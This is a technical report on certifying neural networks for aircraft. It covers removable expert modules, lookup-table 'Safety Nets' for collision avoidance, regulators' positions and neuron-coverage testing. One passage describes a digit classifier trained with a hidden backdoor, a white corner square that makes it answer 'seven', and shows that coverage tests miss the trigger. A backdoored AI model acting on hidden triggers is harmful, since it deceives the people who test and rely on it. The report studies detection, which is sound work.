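Training can make groups of experts easier to separate. In EMO, the router first picks a pool of experts for each document, and all the document's tokens must use experts from that pool. The only labels this needs are document boundaries. Wang and colleagues trained EMO and a standard model on a trillion tokens each, with 128 experts per layer, and then kept only the experts most relevant to one subject. With a quarter of the experts left, the standard model lost about 10 percentage points and EMO lost about 1. With an eighth left, the standard model lost about 15 and EMO about 3. The full EMO model was slightly worse than the full standard model on most of the tests, scoring 12.0 against 13.9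 on school mathematics problems, for example.

EMO's experts formed groups for subjects such as health and US politics. The paper suggests switching off the groups for spam, gambling or adult content in products for children, but does not test this. Its experiments show that the remaining experts can still do what the user wants. For deactivation, an engineer would also need to know whether those experts can still perform unwanted tasks, which a good score in mathematics does not show.

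### Experts built to be left out

FlexOlmo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI, comes closer to what deactivation requires. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) designed it for organisations that want to contribute private data to a shared model and withdraw it later.

They first train a model on public text. Each data owner then makes a copy with two experts, both starting from the public model's weights. The owner freezes the public expert and the attention layers and trains only the second expert, together with its row in the router, on the private data. To build the final model, the developers put all these experts and their rows side by side. An owner's expert i beats the public one when

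r_i·x + b_i > r_pub·x

where x is the list of numbers for the current token, r_i and r_pub are the experts' router rows, and b_i is a negative bias. This has the same form as the router example, where the constant 1.1 favoured expert A. If x were bounded, a sufficiently negative b_i would provably keep an expert off, but the developers can simply delete the expert and its row.

Deleting an expert removes all influence of its owner's data, because training on that data never changed any other weight. The removal is slightly less complete if the developers take the optional final step of tuning all the router rows together on public documents chosen because they resemble the private ones. The remaining rows then keep whatever they learned while the deleted expert was present.

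The full version combines the public expert with seven others, for news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational text, mathematics and Reddit posts. It averaged 52.4 over 31 tasks, compared with 42.4 for the public model. When the researchers removed the news expert, the model got worse at news writing, but its performance on unrelated tasks hardly changed.

But a model can keep an ability after the data for it is removed. The public model, whose training set left out articles that a classifier had identified as news, scored 76.0 on news writing, and the complete FlexOlmo scored 80.7. Deleting the news expert would therefore have done very little to prevent the system from writing news. In mathematics, the public model scored 8.2 and the complete one 48.5, so the experts supplied most of the ability.

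### Training a capability into chosen weights

FlexOlmo protects its shared layers by freezing them. Another approach trains everything together but controls which weights learn from which data. Training works backwards through the network to find each value's gradient, the effect that a small change in it would have on the error. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, multiply the gradient by a chosen factor α as it passes from one value to an earlier one:

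g(v) = sum over u of α(v,u)·g(u)·∂u/∂v

Here g(v) is the gradient at v, and u runs over the values that depend directly on v. Training is normal when α = 1, but no learning signal passes from u back to v when α = 0. The factors α can differ between data points. They do not affect the network's output, so all its parts still contribute to each prediction.

To make a capability removable, the researchers add neurons to certain layers, direct the learning from selected words mainly into those neurons, and delete the neurons after training. They tried a version of this on a model with 700 million parameters, where they confined learning from twenty words related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers.

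The deletion raised the model's loss by 1.69 on virology text and by even more, 1.94, on general educational text. The researchers repaired the general damage with 32 steps of further training, then tried to restore the virology knowledge by training on two examples. At the best point in twenty steps, the loss was still 0.18 above its original level on virology and 0.03 above it on general text. The larger remaining gap on virology shows that the removal was somewhat selective. But an engineer who has to retrain the rest of a network after switching off a module then has a different network to verify.

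In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, several of them Anthropic researchers, block a different set of gradients. Their method, selective gradient masking, reserves some neurons and attention heads in each transformer block for the unwanted subject, which was biology in their main experiment. It calculates all the gradients normally, then sets some to zero just before the weights change.

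| Training text | When the network predicts | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | All weights take part | Reserved weights only |
| Labelled as something else | Reserved weights are zero | All other weights |
| Unlabelled | All weights take part | All weights |

The earlier method blocked the training signal on its way back through the network, which also changed what the remaining weights learned. It let biology text change the weights that carry a layer's results onwards, too. The newer method avoids both problems and trains the other weights to work without the reserved ones, so the researchers can delete the reserved weights without a repair step.

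Researchers trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia, reserving one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons in each block. After deleting the reserved parts, they measured the remaining biology knowledge by how much ordinary training would produce the same loss. The result was about 1 per cent of the full amount, compared with 4 to 5 per cent for models trained without the biology articles.

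Performance on other subjects fell more the closer they were to biology. On culture, geography and history, the model performed as if it had received 5 or 6 per cent less training (the paper gives both figures). On medicine, chemistry and the environment, the reduction was 38 per cent. Leaving out only the biology articles led to a 7 per cent reduction on those neighbouring subjects, which rose to 67 per cent when the neighbouring articles were left out as well.

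Shilov and colleagues then retrained the model on biology until it matched an ordinary one, which took 350 steps and 92 million biology tokens, about two-thirds as many as in the original training set. A model trained without biology articles needed 325 steps. A model treated with RMU, a standard method for suppressing knowledge in a finished model, needed only 50. Fast recovery is a sign that much of the function was still there, so the slow recovery of the first model suggests that little of it was.

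Any configuration that kept the module on would also get a poor version of its function. Even before the deletion, the model had learned biology so inefficiently that it performed as if it had received 85 per cent less training on the subject. Looser masking improved its performance considerably and still allowed strong removal afterwards.

### What the shared layers keep

The main objection to all these designs is that the shared layers may retain part of the unwanted function. In an ordinary program, deactivated and active code may also share library routines, but each routine has its own requirements and tests. Nobody has written requirements for a network's shared layers, so engineers cannot easily tell general-purpose computation from remnants of the unwanted function.

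Some leakage occurs. Shilov and colleagues trained a small model on stories in English and Spanish, treated Spanish as unwanted, and left a fifth of the Spanish text unlabelled. After the deletion, the model was as good at Spanish as if it had been trained normally on 965,000 Spanish tokens, which is under 1 per cent of the 144 million unlabelled tokens in its training data. When they let biology text update the shared attention layers in the Wikipedia model, the trade-off between removing biology and keeping other knowledge got worse. GRAM deliberately allows such updates. In its main experiment, half of the batches of restricted text also changed the shared core, which helps the model learn the subject but makes that knowledge harder to separate.

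Defenders reply that the learning tends to collect in the module even without labels, an effect that Cloud and colleagues call absorption. Once a module has features that help with a subject, it reduces the error on similar text, which leaves less for the other weights to learn. Cloud and colleagues confined learning about the word "California" to a single number in the model's internal state, and that number also came to represent Oregon, Texas and Sacramento. Roland and colleagues tested GRAM with half the labels missing. On the subjects it was supposed to lose, it still reached only the level that an ordinary model reaches after 60 per cent of its training, compared with 85 per cent when only the labelled text was filtered out. Absorption also has a drawback, since an engineer who wanted to remove only what the model knows about California would remove some of what it knows about Texas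 as well.

They also reply that a fair comparison is with a model that never saw the restricted data. Roland and colleagues trained one model without stories about deadlines, and it still predicted such stories as well as an ordinary model after 65 per cent of its training. For GRAM with the deadline module off, the figure was 61 per cent. By this standard, GRAM's core retained nothing extra, because general knowledge of stories explains what was left. Across models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the gap between removed and retained subjects grew with size for both GRAM and filtered models, although the researchers ran the two largest sizes only once.

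That is a good answer for a company that wants to restrict access to what a model learned from certain documents. It is less useful for aircraft, where the concern is what the system can do, regardless of its training data. Cloud and colleagues trained a network to compress and rebuild images of only five of the ten handwritten digits, yet its compressed codes still held enough information to rebuild the other five with low error. Their routed version separated the digits better. It stored 0 to 4 in one half of its code and 5 to 9 in the other, and a decoder trained only on the second half of the code produced nearly the same image for every digit from 0 to 4.

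Roland and colleagues accept that it may be impossible to separate two capabilities that overlap substantially. The landing system might have this problem with hangars. If it has to distinguish hangar roofs from runways, it needs some information about hangars, and engineers cannot switch all of that off.

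## The view that behaviour should be checked instead of structure

The 1992 aviation standard requires structural coverage because tests written from requirements can't rule out behaviour that no requirement mentions. Finding unused code was not the main purpose. An engineer who could compare a program's output with the right answer for every possible input could rule out such behaviour directly, so it would matter much less whether part of the program does nothing.

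Suppose the pump's pressure sensor can deliver only whole numbers from −1 to 100, and the mode can be 0, 1 or 2. The function has 306 possible inputs. If the requirements gave the right output for each one, the team could quickly test them all. They would find that the pump starts when a broken wire makes the sensor report −1, a fault that the coverage record did not reveal. They would also check the mode 2 branch without finding out whether any caller uses it.

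Few useful programs have so few inputs or such complete requirements, but some neural networks come close because engineers trained them to imitate a table of correct answers.

### A network with a list of its own mistakes

ACAS X is a family of collision-avoidance systems meant to replace the system airliners carry now. Its designers calculated in advance a score for each possible advisory, such as "turn left" or "clear of conflict", in each situation. In flight, the system issues the advisory with the highest score. The tables of scores need at least 4 GiB of memory, while a current flight management computer may have 512 MB. Researchers therefore trained networks to reproduce the tables. According to *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (2021), one such project replaced a two-gigabyte table with 45 small networks that took up 2.4 MB.

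A network trained this way gets some entries wrong. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, describe a remedy they tested at the German Aerospace Center:

1. Train the networks on every entry in the table.
2. Run them on every entry again and compare each advisory with the table's.
3. Wherever the two disagree, store the input and the correct advisory in a separate lookup table.
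4. In flight, round the aircraft's situation to the nearest grid point (a combination of values that has an entry in the original table). Search the lookup table first, and use the network only if the search finds nothing.

Developers normally avoid testing a network on its training data, because a network that has memorised the examples may fail on new ones. Here there are no new examples, so the aim is to memorise the training data.

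The researchers built Safety Nets for HCAS and VCAS, two simplified open-source systems inspired by early ACAS X prototypes.

| | HCAS (turns) | VCAS (climbs and descents) |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Hidden layers in each | 3 layers of 100 units | 5 layers of 100 units |
| Grid points for each network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Share the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of all networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
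| Size of the lookup tables | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

The lookup tables hold about 7,500 corrections for HCAS and 810,000 for VCAS. A worse network would need more corrections, but the complete system would still give the right advisory at every grid point. A dead unit in one of these networks would waste a little memory and time without affecting safety. Christensen and colleagues also tried GELU and LeakyReLU, a variant of ReLU that keeps units from dying by letting a small signal through when the sum is negative, but plain ReLU needed the fewest corrections.

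The comparison is quick enough to repeat after every change. On a workstation processor, a VCAS answer took about 46 microseconds, so computing answers for all 36 million grid points would take about half an hour. One reason to worry about dead code is that a later change might activate it, and repeating the comparison largely removes that worry.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published objectives for machine learning in aircraft, and Christensen and colleagues argue that the comparison helps to meet eleven of them. This mapping is their own proposal, and it covers only the trained part of the system. One of the eleven objectives is for developers to provide a numerical limit on how much worse a network may perform on unseen inputs. For a Safety Net the limit is zero, because there are no unseen inputs. None of the eleven concerns individual units or weights. The code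 that rounds the inputs, searches the lookup table and runs the network is ordinary software, so the usual coverage rules still apply to it.

### Whether the network is worth having

The Safety Net for HCAS is about 860 times smaller than the 4 GiB table for the full ACAS X, and the one for VCAS is about 18 times smaller. But HCAS and VCAS are simplified systems that cover only a small part of what ACAS X does. HCAS, for example, assumes that both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second.

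It is fairer to compare a Safety Net with a plain table for the same grid points. A Safety Net returns only an advisory, without the scores behind it, so the table would need just one byte per point. That comes to about 2 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS. Both tables would be smaller than the corresponding Safety Nets and would contain no network to certify. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a more compact file format would reduce the VCAS Safety Net to 20 MiB, but the plain table could also shrink, to about 17 MiB, because half a byte is enough to encode nine advisories.

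The networks might be more useful on the full problem, where the researchers estimate about 1.2 billion grid points for each horizontal network. If the networks still got 99.65 per cent right, each would need 4.2 million corrections, which would take up about 840 MiB in the present format. Christensen and colleagues say that a production version would be considerably larger than their prototypes. Engineers can also compress tables without a network, as *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) does with graphs of yes-or-no questions. The Safety Nets are therefore better evidence that engineers can check a network completely than that they need one for this task.

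### Between the grid points

An aircraft is almost never exactly at a grid point. The HCAS grid has points at ranges of 5,000 and 7,000 feet and none between them. Suppose that "turn left" scores 10 higher than "clear of conflict" at 5,000 feet and 2 lower at 7,000. The original table-based systems interpolate the scores, so they would advise turning left at ranges up to about 6,667 feet. A Safety Net rounds to the nearest grid point and stops advising the turn at 6,000. Between 6,000 and about 6,667 feet, the systems give different advice, although they agree at every point that anyone compared.

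The check would say even less if engineers left out the rounding and gave the network the exact range. Three ReLU units could add this amount to the score for some other advisory, where x is the range in thousands of feet:

s(x) = 100·(ReLU(x − 5.9) − 2·ReLU(x − 6) + ReLU(x − 6.1))

The three terms add up to zero at 5, 7 and every other grid point, but at x = 6 they add up to 10, which might be enough to make the system recommend a turn in the wrong direction. An engineer who tested only grid points could delete all three units and see no difference. With the rounding in place, deleting them would never change the output, because no range between 5,000 and 7,000 feet reaches the network. This guarantee depends on limiting the network's inputs to a finite list. *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* proposed the same rounding in 2021 to make verification efficient.

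In *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (2021), Damour, De Grancey and colleagues divided the continuous input space into boxes with grid points at their corners. For each box, they used solvers like those that can prove a unit dead to find every advisory the network could give anywhere inside. The box passed if the table allowed all of those advisories there. Otherwise, their Safety Net took over.

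This method would catch the three units if they produced an advisory that the table doesn't allow in that box. It is less strict where the table gives different advisories at different corners of a box. If one corner has "turn left" and another has "clear of conflict", the network may give either answer anywhere between them, so the proof doesn't establish where the advice changes.

Checking boxes also takes far more computation than checking points. Letting all five inputs vary would have produced about 37 billion boxes. Damour and colleagues reduced this to 304,000 by fixing both aircraft's speeds and considering only the moment when vertical separation is already lost. A fast approximate method settled many of these boxes, and the exact solvers then took between 48 and 63 hours on the rest, depending on the network design. Christensen and colleagues could cover every time step in both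 systems because they checked only points.

Neither method tests whether the table's advice is good. A Safety Net reproduces any mistake in the table, and an advisory that looks right by itself may be part of a sequence that ends in a collision. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed whole encounters and found the compressed system unsafe, even assuming perfect sensors, aircraft that follow advice instantly and an intruder that flies straight. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, did prove that networks inspired by ACAS X avoid collisions as long as the aircraft stay within assumed limits. Their proof combined bounds on the networks' outputs with a model of how aircraft move. When they relaxed the limits on the aircraft, unsafe encounters became possible.

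Proofs about whole encounters can show that the system prevents collisions, but they leave other behaviour unchecked. A network might order pointless turns in empty sky without ever causing a collision. Comparing the network with the table would expose those turns, unless the table also called for them. An engineer who wants to exclude unintended functionality therefore needs both the proofs and the comparison.

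### The cruise-level adviser

Regulators have begun to consider networks based on their design, data and test results. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins Aerospace, describe the company's Recommended Cruise Level function, which suggests efficient altitudes to the pilot. The function uses a compact neural network in place of an algorithm that needed much more computation.

Collins gave the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) a paper describing the network's design, operating conditions, training data and training process, along with test results showing that it met its requirements. They then agreed on what kind of evidence would satisfy the regulations (the "means of compliance"), and the FAA recorded the agreement in an approved Issue Paper, which it uses to settle novel questions case by case. Bezzecchi and colleagues don't mention any argument about which weights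 the network needs, though they don't say that Collins offered none.

The agreement only weakly supports replacing structural checks with behavioural ones. The function is level D software because it only advises a pilot, who makes the decision. That level doesn't require structural coverage even for conventional programs, so the FAA had no such requirement to waive. The agreement also covers only evidence and doesn't approve a finished product.

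A network at level A, where the coverage rules are strictest, would be a more telling case, but regulators aren't ready for one. Bezzecchi and colleagues reported in 2025 that EASA would not at first accept machine-learning parts at levels A or B. European and American committees were drafting a joint standard that would start with only levels C and D.

The FAA leans towards checking the product, and has criticised the draft standard for concentrating on how developers work instead of evaluating the network they deploy. It wants developers to set requirements for six characteristics, including precision, expected error and sensitivity to small changes in the input, and to show that the deployed system meets those requirements. Several of these characteristics are statistical, so a network could meet the requirements and still be wrong on rare inputs. The FAA also uses "unintended behavior"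 to mean a network's output on inputs outside its intended domain. It would class a strange output on an input inside that domain as an error, but the same output could be unintended functionality as this report uses the term.

### Too many images and no table

A camera-based function has far too many inputs for a complete comparison. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, the size of the handwritten digits that Serra and colleagues used, has 784 pixels with 256 possible values each. The number of possible images is

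256⁷⁸⁴ = 2⁶²⁷² ≈ 10¹⁸⁸⁸

Four such pixels have 4.3 billion possible combinations, more than a hundred times the number of grid points in all of VCAS. At 20 microseconds per image, the time an HCAS answer took, checking every 4-by-4-pixel image would take about 10²⁶ years.

Most of these images are static, but excluding them would require an exact description of the images a camera can produce, and nobody has one.

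A solver can check all possible images at once, as Serra and colleagues did when they proved that some units were dead for every possible 28-by-28 image. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) describes formal verification as intractable for networks of more than a few thousand neurons. That limit is a rule of thumb, because difficulty depends on the network and the question as well as on size.

The lack of a specification is a harder obstacle, because faster computers wouldn't remove it. An engineer can prove that a unit is dead without a specification, but to prove that a network recognises runways, they would need a formula for deciding which arrangements of pixels show a runway. Anyone who had that formula could use it in place of the network. Engineers can still prove narrower claims, such as that slightly brightening a particular photograph never changes the network's answer, but each proof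 covers only images very similar to one that somebody has already labelled.

In *Runway Sign Classifier*, Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues (2023) describe a system, designed for level C, that finds and reads airport signs in pictures from a camera on the aircraft. They had no table to compare it against, so they instead treated the training and test images as the requirements and specified what the images had to include: three airports, four kinds of weather, four times of day, and three ranges each of distance, camera height and sideways offset. These combine in 1,296 ways, few enough to check individually. But each combination covers countless different images, and the list doesn't specify, for instance, whether a vehicle hides part of the sign.

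In *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*, a NASA report written to inform the FAA, Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024) also propose measuring how well the inputs and data cover the requirements. They leave open how much coverage would be enough.

Because such a list can't guarantee correct answers, Dmitriev and colleagues added a check that runs in flight. Two networks of different designs process each picture, and a monitor blocks the result if they name different signs or if the areas they mark overlap too little. Different people developed the networks, in different programming languages and with images from different flight simulators, so the networks are less likely to share an unintended response. But both sets of images show the same three airports. If a hangar stands behind a certain sign in both simulators, both networks may learn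 to rely on it, and their matching answers will pass the monitor.

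## Whether neuron coverage shows what the tests exercised

Without a table of correct answers for a neural network that processes camera images, an engineer must rely on a limited set of tests and needs to know what they left out. For ordinary software, structural coverage shows which code the tests did not run. But a single test can run all of a network's code, so researchers have looked for measures based on what its units do.

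The measures below all list certain items in the network and report the share that the tests cover:

coverage = covered items / all items

Coverage measures differ in what they count as an item. Pei and colleagues began in 2017 by counting single units. *DeepGauge* (2018) added finer measures based on each unit's lowest and highest outputs on the training data, here called low and high. *Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), by Sun, Huang and colleagues, adapted MC/DC by treating each unit as a decision and the units in the layer before it as its conditions.

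| Measure | Items | Rule for covering an item | Meaning of an uncovered item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | Every unit | On some test, output > t | No test drove the unit above the threshold t |
| k-multisection coverage | k equal sections of each unit's range from low to high | On some test, the output falls in the section | No test produced those values |
| Boundary coverage | Two regions for each unit | On some test, output < low (first region) or output > high (second region) | The unit stayed on that side of its training range |
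| Strong activation coverage | One region for each unit | On some test, output > high | No test drove the unit above its training range |
| Sign-sign coverage | Every pair of units in adjacent layers | Between two tests, both units switch on or off, and no other unit in the first layer does | No two tests isolated the first unit's effect on the second |

### One unit under several measures

With a threshold of zero, the input x1 = 0.8, x2 = 0.3 covers h1 and h2 in the four-unit network, so neuron coverage is 50 per cent. A second test with both inputs at 1 covers h4 and raises coverage to 75 per cent, which is the maximum because h3 is dead.

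A higher threshold makes an uncovered unit harder to interpret. The output of h4 never exceeds 0.1, so no test can cover it at a threshold of 0.1 or more, although it can add 1 to y. Dividing the layer's outputs by the largest one hardly helps, because h1 is 1.5 where h4 peaks, so h4 then reaches only about 0.07. The threshold can also greatly change a network's total coverage. In *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) measured coverage in ten image classifiers with 5 to 54 layers. In the deepest one, the same test images gave 99.95 per cent coverage at a threshold of 0.3 and 20.36 per cent at 0.9.

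The multisection measure is harder to satisfy. If h4's outputs on the training data spanned its whole range, from 0 to 0.1, ten sections would each be 0.01 wide. Any test on which h4 outputs 0 covers the lowest section, but the highest requires x1 + x2 to be at least 1.99, which happens about once in 20,000 uniformly random inputs. The measure is of little use for choosing between individual tests because, as *DeepGini* (2019) points out, a single test usually puts each unit in exactly one section, so almost every test scores the same.

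A gap in boundary coverage usually means only that the tests resemble the training data, which may be what the engineer wanted. A covered region is more informative. If the training data had missed h4's corner of the square, h4's low and high would both be 0, and the first test to activate h4 would cover its upper region. The engineer would learn that the network had entered a state it never reached in training.

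Sign-sign coverage cannot apply directly to h4 and y, because y has no ReLU to switch. A variant called sign-value coverage instead requires the second unit's value to change by at least a threshold that the developer chooses. With a threshold of 0.4, the inputs (0.96, 0.90) and (1.00, 0.94) satisfy it, because only h4 switches between them and y rises from 1.42 to 1.90. Of that increase, 0.40 comes from h4 and 0.08 from h1.

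No pair of tests can do the same for h3, which never switches. Two units with identical incoming weights and biases always switch together, so no pair of tests can isolate either one. An uncovered pair of units may therefore be impossible to cover even when both units matter.

A pair of units can also count as covered when the first unit's change would not have switched the second by itself. In an example from Sun and colleagues, one unit switches off between two tests, lowering its output from 0.4 to 0. Another unit in the same layer counts as on in both tests, but its output rises from 0 to 2. The sum in a unit in the next layer falls from 0.8 to −14, and the first unit and this next-layer unit count as a covered pair. But the first unit accounts for only 0.8 of the fall. If it alone had changed, the sum would have been exactly 0, which their rule does not count as a switch. This can't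 happen in ordinary MC/DC, because a condition that stays true has no magnitude that could change.

### A hundred tests that miss h4

Because h4 acts only where x1 + x2 exceeds 1.9, which is 0.5 per cent of the input domain, the probability that 100 uniformly random tests all miss it is

0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61

A tester needs 598 random tests for a 95 per cent chance of activating h4 at least once. A tester who chose extreme inputs would activate it with one test, but in a camera image the conditions that activate a unit may not lie at any obvious extreme.

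To interpret the gap, an engineer needs to know what the network is for. Suppose x1 and x2 are the scaled temperatures of two batteries and y sets the flow of coolant. When both batteries are close to their limits, h4 makes the flow rise steeply. The four explanations for a gap in ordinary code then become:

- A test is missing. The requirements call for extra coolant when both batteries are very hot, and the tester overlooked this. The team adds the test.
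- A requirement is missing. The battery specialists wanted the extra flow, and the training data included it, but nobody wrote it down. The team writes the requirement and then the test.
- The unit is unwanted. A few training examples had wrong flow values, and h4 learned to reproduce them. In DO-178C terms it resembles extraneous code, but not dead code, because it can still act. The team has to remove the behaviour.
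- The unit is deactivated. Another vehicle needs the extra flow, while in this one a separate limiter keeps x1 + x2 at or below 1.9. The team keeps the unit and shows that the limiter works.

In all four stories about h4, the weights are the same and h4 was silent in all 100 tests. Examining the network more closely would not help tell the stories apart, because that requires knowing the intended function. A proof can, however, distinguish h4 from the dead unit h3, which was also silent in every test.

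With the pump function, the team could check the requirements, the design and every call. No requirement corresponds to h4 in particular, but the engineer can work out from its incoming weights which inputs activate it, then ask the specialists what the coolant should do when x1 + x2 exceeds 1.9. The engineer can use their answer to decide between the first three explanations, and can check the fourth against the limiter's design. The silent unit is therefore useful for finding a neglected set of inputs.

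It works because h4 is in the first layer and has only two inputs. In a deep image network, the region where a unit acts may consist of many scattered pieces in a space with thousands of dimensions, and no specialist could judge a description of it. A tool might instead produce one image that activates the unit. Somebody would still have to decide the correct output for that image, and under DO-178C the test would not count unless it came from a requirement. Pei and colleagues avoided the need for a correct answer by searching for inputs on which several similar networks disagreed, since at least one of them must then be wrong. Like the monitor in the runway sign classifier, this search misses any unintended response that all the networks share.

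In *The Utility of Neural Network Test Coverage Measures*, Ashmore and Banks (2021) argue that the usual reasoning behind test coverage does not apply to neural networks. Ordinary coverage depends on a complete set of requirements, a way to divide them into smaller ones, a close link between behaviour and code structure, and an efficient way to measure coverage. They conclude that networks have none of these. They did not test their argument experimentally, but Ashmore had co-written the paper that adapted MC/DC and so had less reason than most to dismiss the measures.

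### Does coverage rise when tests find errors?

Most experiments have tested whether inputs that expose errors also raise coverage, which is not the question that matters in certification. A common method is to add adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make the network answer wrongly, and see whether coverage rises. It usually does, but any new inputs may have the same effect.

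Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, separated the two effects in language models. They started with 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly, then added either altered texts that it still got right or altered texts that it now got wrong. In one task, the model decides whether two questions mean the same thing. Changing "How" to "Htow" did not change its answer, but changing "medicine" to "medicwne" reversed it.

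In decoder-only models, the type that includes Llama-2, the harmless changes raised strong activation coverage by 21.8 percentage points and the harmful ones raised it by 22.6. The gap was wider for neuron coverage at a threshold of 0.75, which rose by 1.9 points with the harmless changes and 4.1 with the harmful ones. Both differences were statistically significant, but the average gap across all measures and model types was only about 0.3 points. Nearly all the increase came from adding new text, whether or not the model made a mistake on it.

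Ren and colleagues averaged each unit's output over a whole text before comparing it with the threshold. A unit that responded strongly to one word, such as one of the "weather" detectors in OPT, could therefore count as inactive in a long text.

Earlier studies had reached similar or worse results with image networks. *Weight-based Semantic Testing Approach for Deep Neural Networks* (Alshareef, Berthier and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2019 study by Li and colleagues that found no correlation between the number of natural inputs a network misclassified and their structural coverage. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) reports that Harel-Canada and colleagues tested neuron coverage as a goal for generating tests in 2020, and found that pursuing higher coverage could produce less natural inputs and even correlate negatively with fault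 detection. *Neuron Sensitivity Guided Test Case Selection for Deep Learning Testing* (2023) reports that using coverage to decide which tests to run first was neither effective nor efficient.

### The case for measuring it anyway

Kim and colleagues reply that coverage is different from fault detection. In ordinary software, one test that triggers a failure usually covers less code than a large set of routine tests that pass. A low coverage score for a set of adversarial examples therefore doesn't prove that the measure is bad.

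Kim and colleagues also question the use of adversarial examples as the faults in most evaluations, since developers' mistakes include errors in the training code and badly chosen settings. They created 101 versions of an image classifier that imitated such mistakes. The ordinary test images exposed 44 of them, and images altered in ways that left the original network's answers unchanged exposed 46. The difference is small, but it weakens the inference from Ren's experiment. Changes that don't affect one version's answers may reveal a defect in another, so a coverage measure isn't necessarily failing when it rises for both seemingly harmless and adversarial changes.

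Coverage can also reveal that a test set lacks variety. In *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022) built sets of 800 handwritten digits that contained between one and ten different digits. Eleven of the fourteen coverage measures they tried were highest when all ten were present, while accuracy stayed between about 96 and 97.5 per cent and did not reveal that digits were missing. Checking the labels would also have revealed this, but a camera network may need varieties of input for which nobody has labels. Ren and colleagues found that coverage tracked the spread of the inputs in 26 of 33 configurations, and the balance between categories in 30.

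Ashmore and Banks suggest further uses, such as comparing training data with independent test data, deciding whether to collect more examples, and watching for unusual activation patterns in service. Pei and colleagues report that their tool exposed thousands of wrong responses, including a simulated steering decision that would have sent a car into a guard rail, and that retraining on its tests raised accuracy by up to 3 per cent. But the tool searched for disagreement between networks and higher coverage at the same time, so these results do not show how much coverage contributed.

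Some researchers have tried to repair the measures by no longer checking units off a list. One newer measure, NLC, adds up how much the outputs within each layer vary, individually and together, across the test set. Kim and colleagues object that a score like this can fall when engineers add tests. If two tests give a unit outputs of 10 and −10, the variance is 100, and adding tests that give 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5. NLC's inventors proposed ignoring any test that lowers the score, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. Over 20 random orders of the same images, Kim and colleagues found differences of up to 10.42 per cent. A more basic problem for certification is that such a score doesn't identify uncovered items, so an engineer has no gaps to explain.

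Alshareef and colleagues keep the coverage gaps but rank them by importance. They extract features from the network's activity on training data, estimate how sensitive a simplified model of the network is to each feature, and give more weight in the coverage score to those it is more sensitive to. This directs testing towards the features that usually matter. It would do little to help test a unit like h4 if the training data never activated it, because a unit that always outputs zero adds nothing to the extracted features.

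### Silent units and hidden functions

Usman and colleagues also measured a small network that estimates an aircraft's distance from the centre line of a runway and the angle at which it is pointing. After 7,386 simulated test images, about 32 per cent of the network's units had never been active at a threshold of zero. The researchers thought the images might not have tested the network sufficiently. Elsewhere, they describe a never-covered unit as either unnecessary or untested.

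Engineers could probably find out which of the runway network's silent units are dead and which are only dormant. Its images have just 128 pixels, far fewer than the 784 in the networks for which Serra and colleagues proved units dead. If the network uses ReLU, a solver could tell the two kinds apart and produce, for each dormant unit, an input that activates it. That input might be meaningless static, but if it looked like a runway, the team would have found a case that its tests had missed.

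Neuron coverage has a more serious problem when no unit is silent. In another experiment, Usman and colleagues gave a digit classifier a backdoor, a hidden response to a particular mark. They put a white square in the corner of 600 of the 60,000 training images and trained the network to classify those images as sevens. It classified 98.63 per cent of ordinary test images correctly but only 10.38 per cent of marked ones, roughly the share that really were sevens.

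The researchers then measured coverage on 1,000 ordinary images, none of which had the square. Neuron coverage at a threshold of zero was 100 per cent. The images had activated every unit without triggering the backdoor, so an engineer looking for uncovered units would have found none. Sign-sign coverage failed in the opposite way, staying at 0 per cent even after the researchers replaced a tenth of the images with ones that had the square.

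Boundary and multisection coverage did rise when marked images entered the test set. No more than one ordinary image reached any boundary region, but once 100 of the 1,000 images had the square, about 65 reached the same region. That is a strong signal, but it appears only after somebody has thought of testing the square. Before that, the region was one of a great many empty ones, and an engineer would have had no reason to single it out. In the digit classifiers that Usman and colleagues measured separately, all 10,000 standard test images covered only about 1 per cent of the upper regions.

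Neuron coverage can therefore find some untested parts of a network. If a ReLU unit outputs zero on every test, the tests have not exercised what it does when active. But such a unit is weak evidence of an unintended function, since it may be dead, like h3, or have an intended purpose, such as the emergency cooling that h4 might have been meant for. Even when the tests activate every unit, as in the network with the backdoor, an input that nobody tried may still trigger an unintended function.

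## Whether pruning removes only what is unused

Pruning a network means setting some of its weights to zero or deleting whole units, usually to make it smaller or faster. Researchers have pruned half or more of a network's weights with little change in its accuracy. This seems to be good evidence that trained networks contain many unused parts, and that pruning them is like removing dead code from a program.

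Removing dead code should leave a program's behavior exactly the same on every input it can receive. Researchers who prune a network claim only that its average score on a sample of inputs will stay about the same, which can be true even if the deletion changes the network's behavior on some inputs.

### Three ways to score a weight

Most pruning methods give every weight a score and delete the weights with the lowest scores. The simplest score is the weight's size:

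magnitude score = |w|

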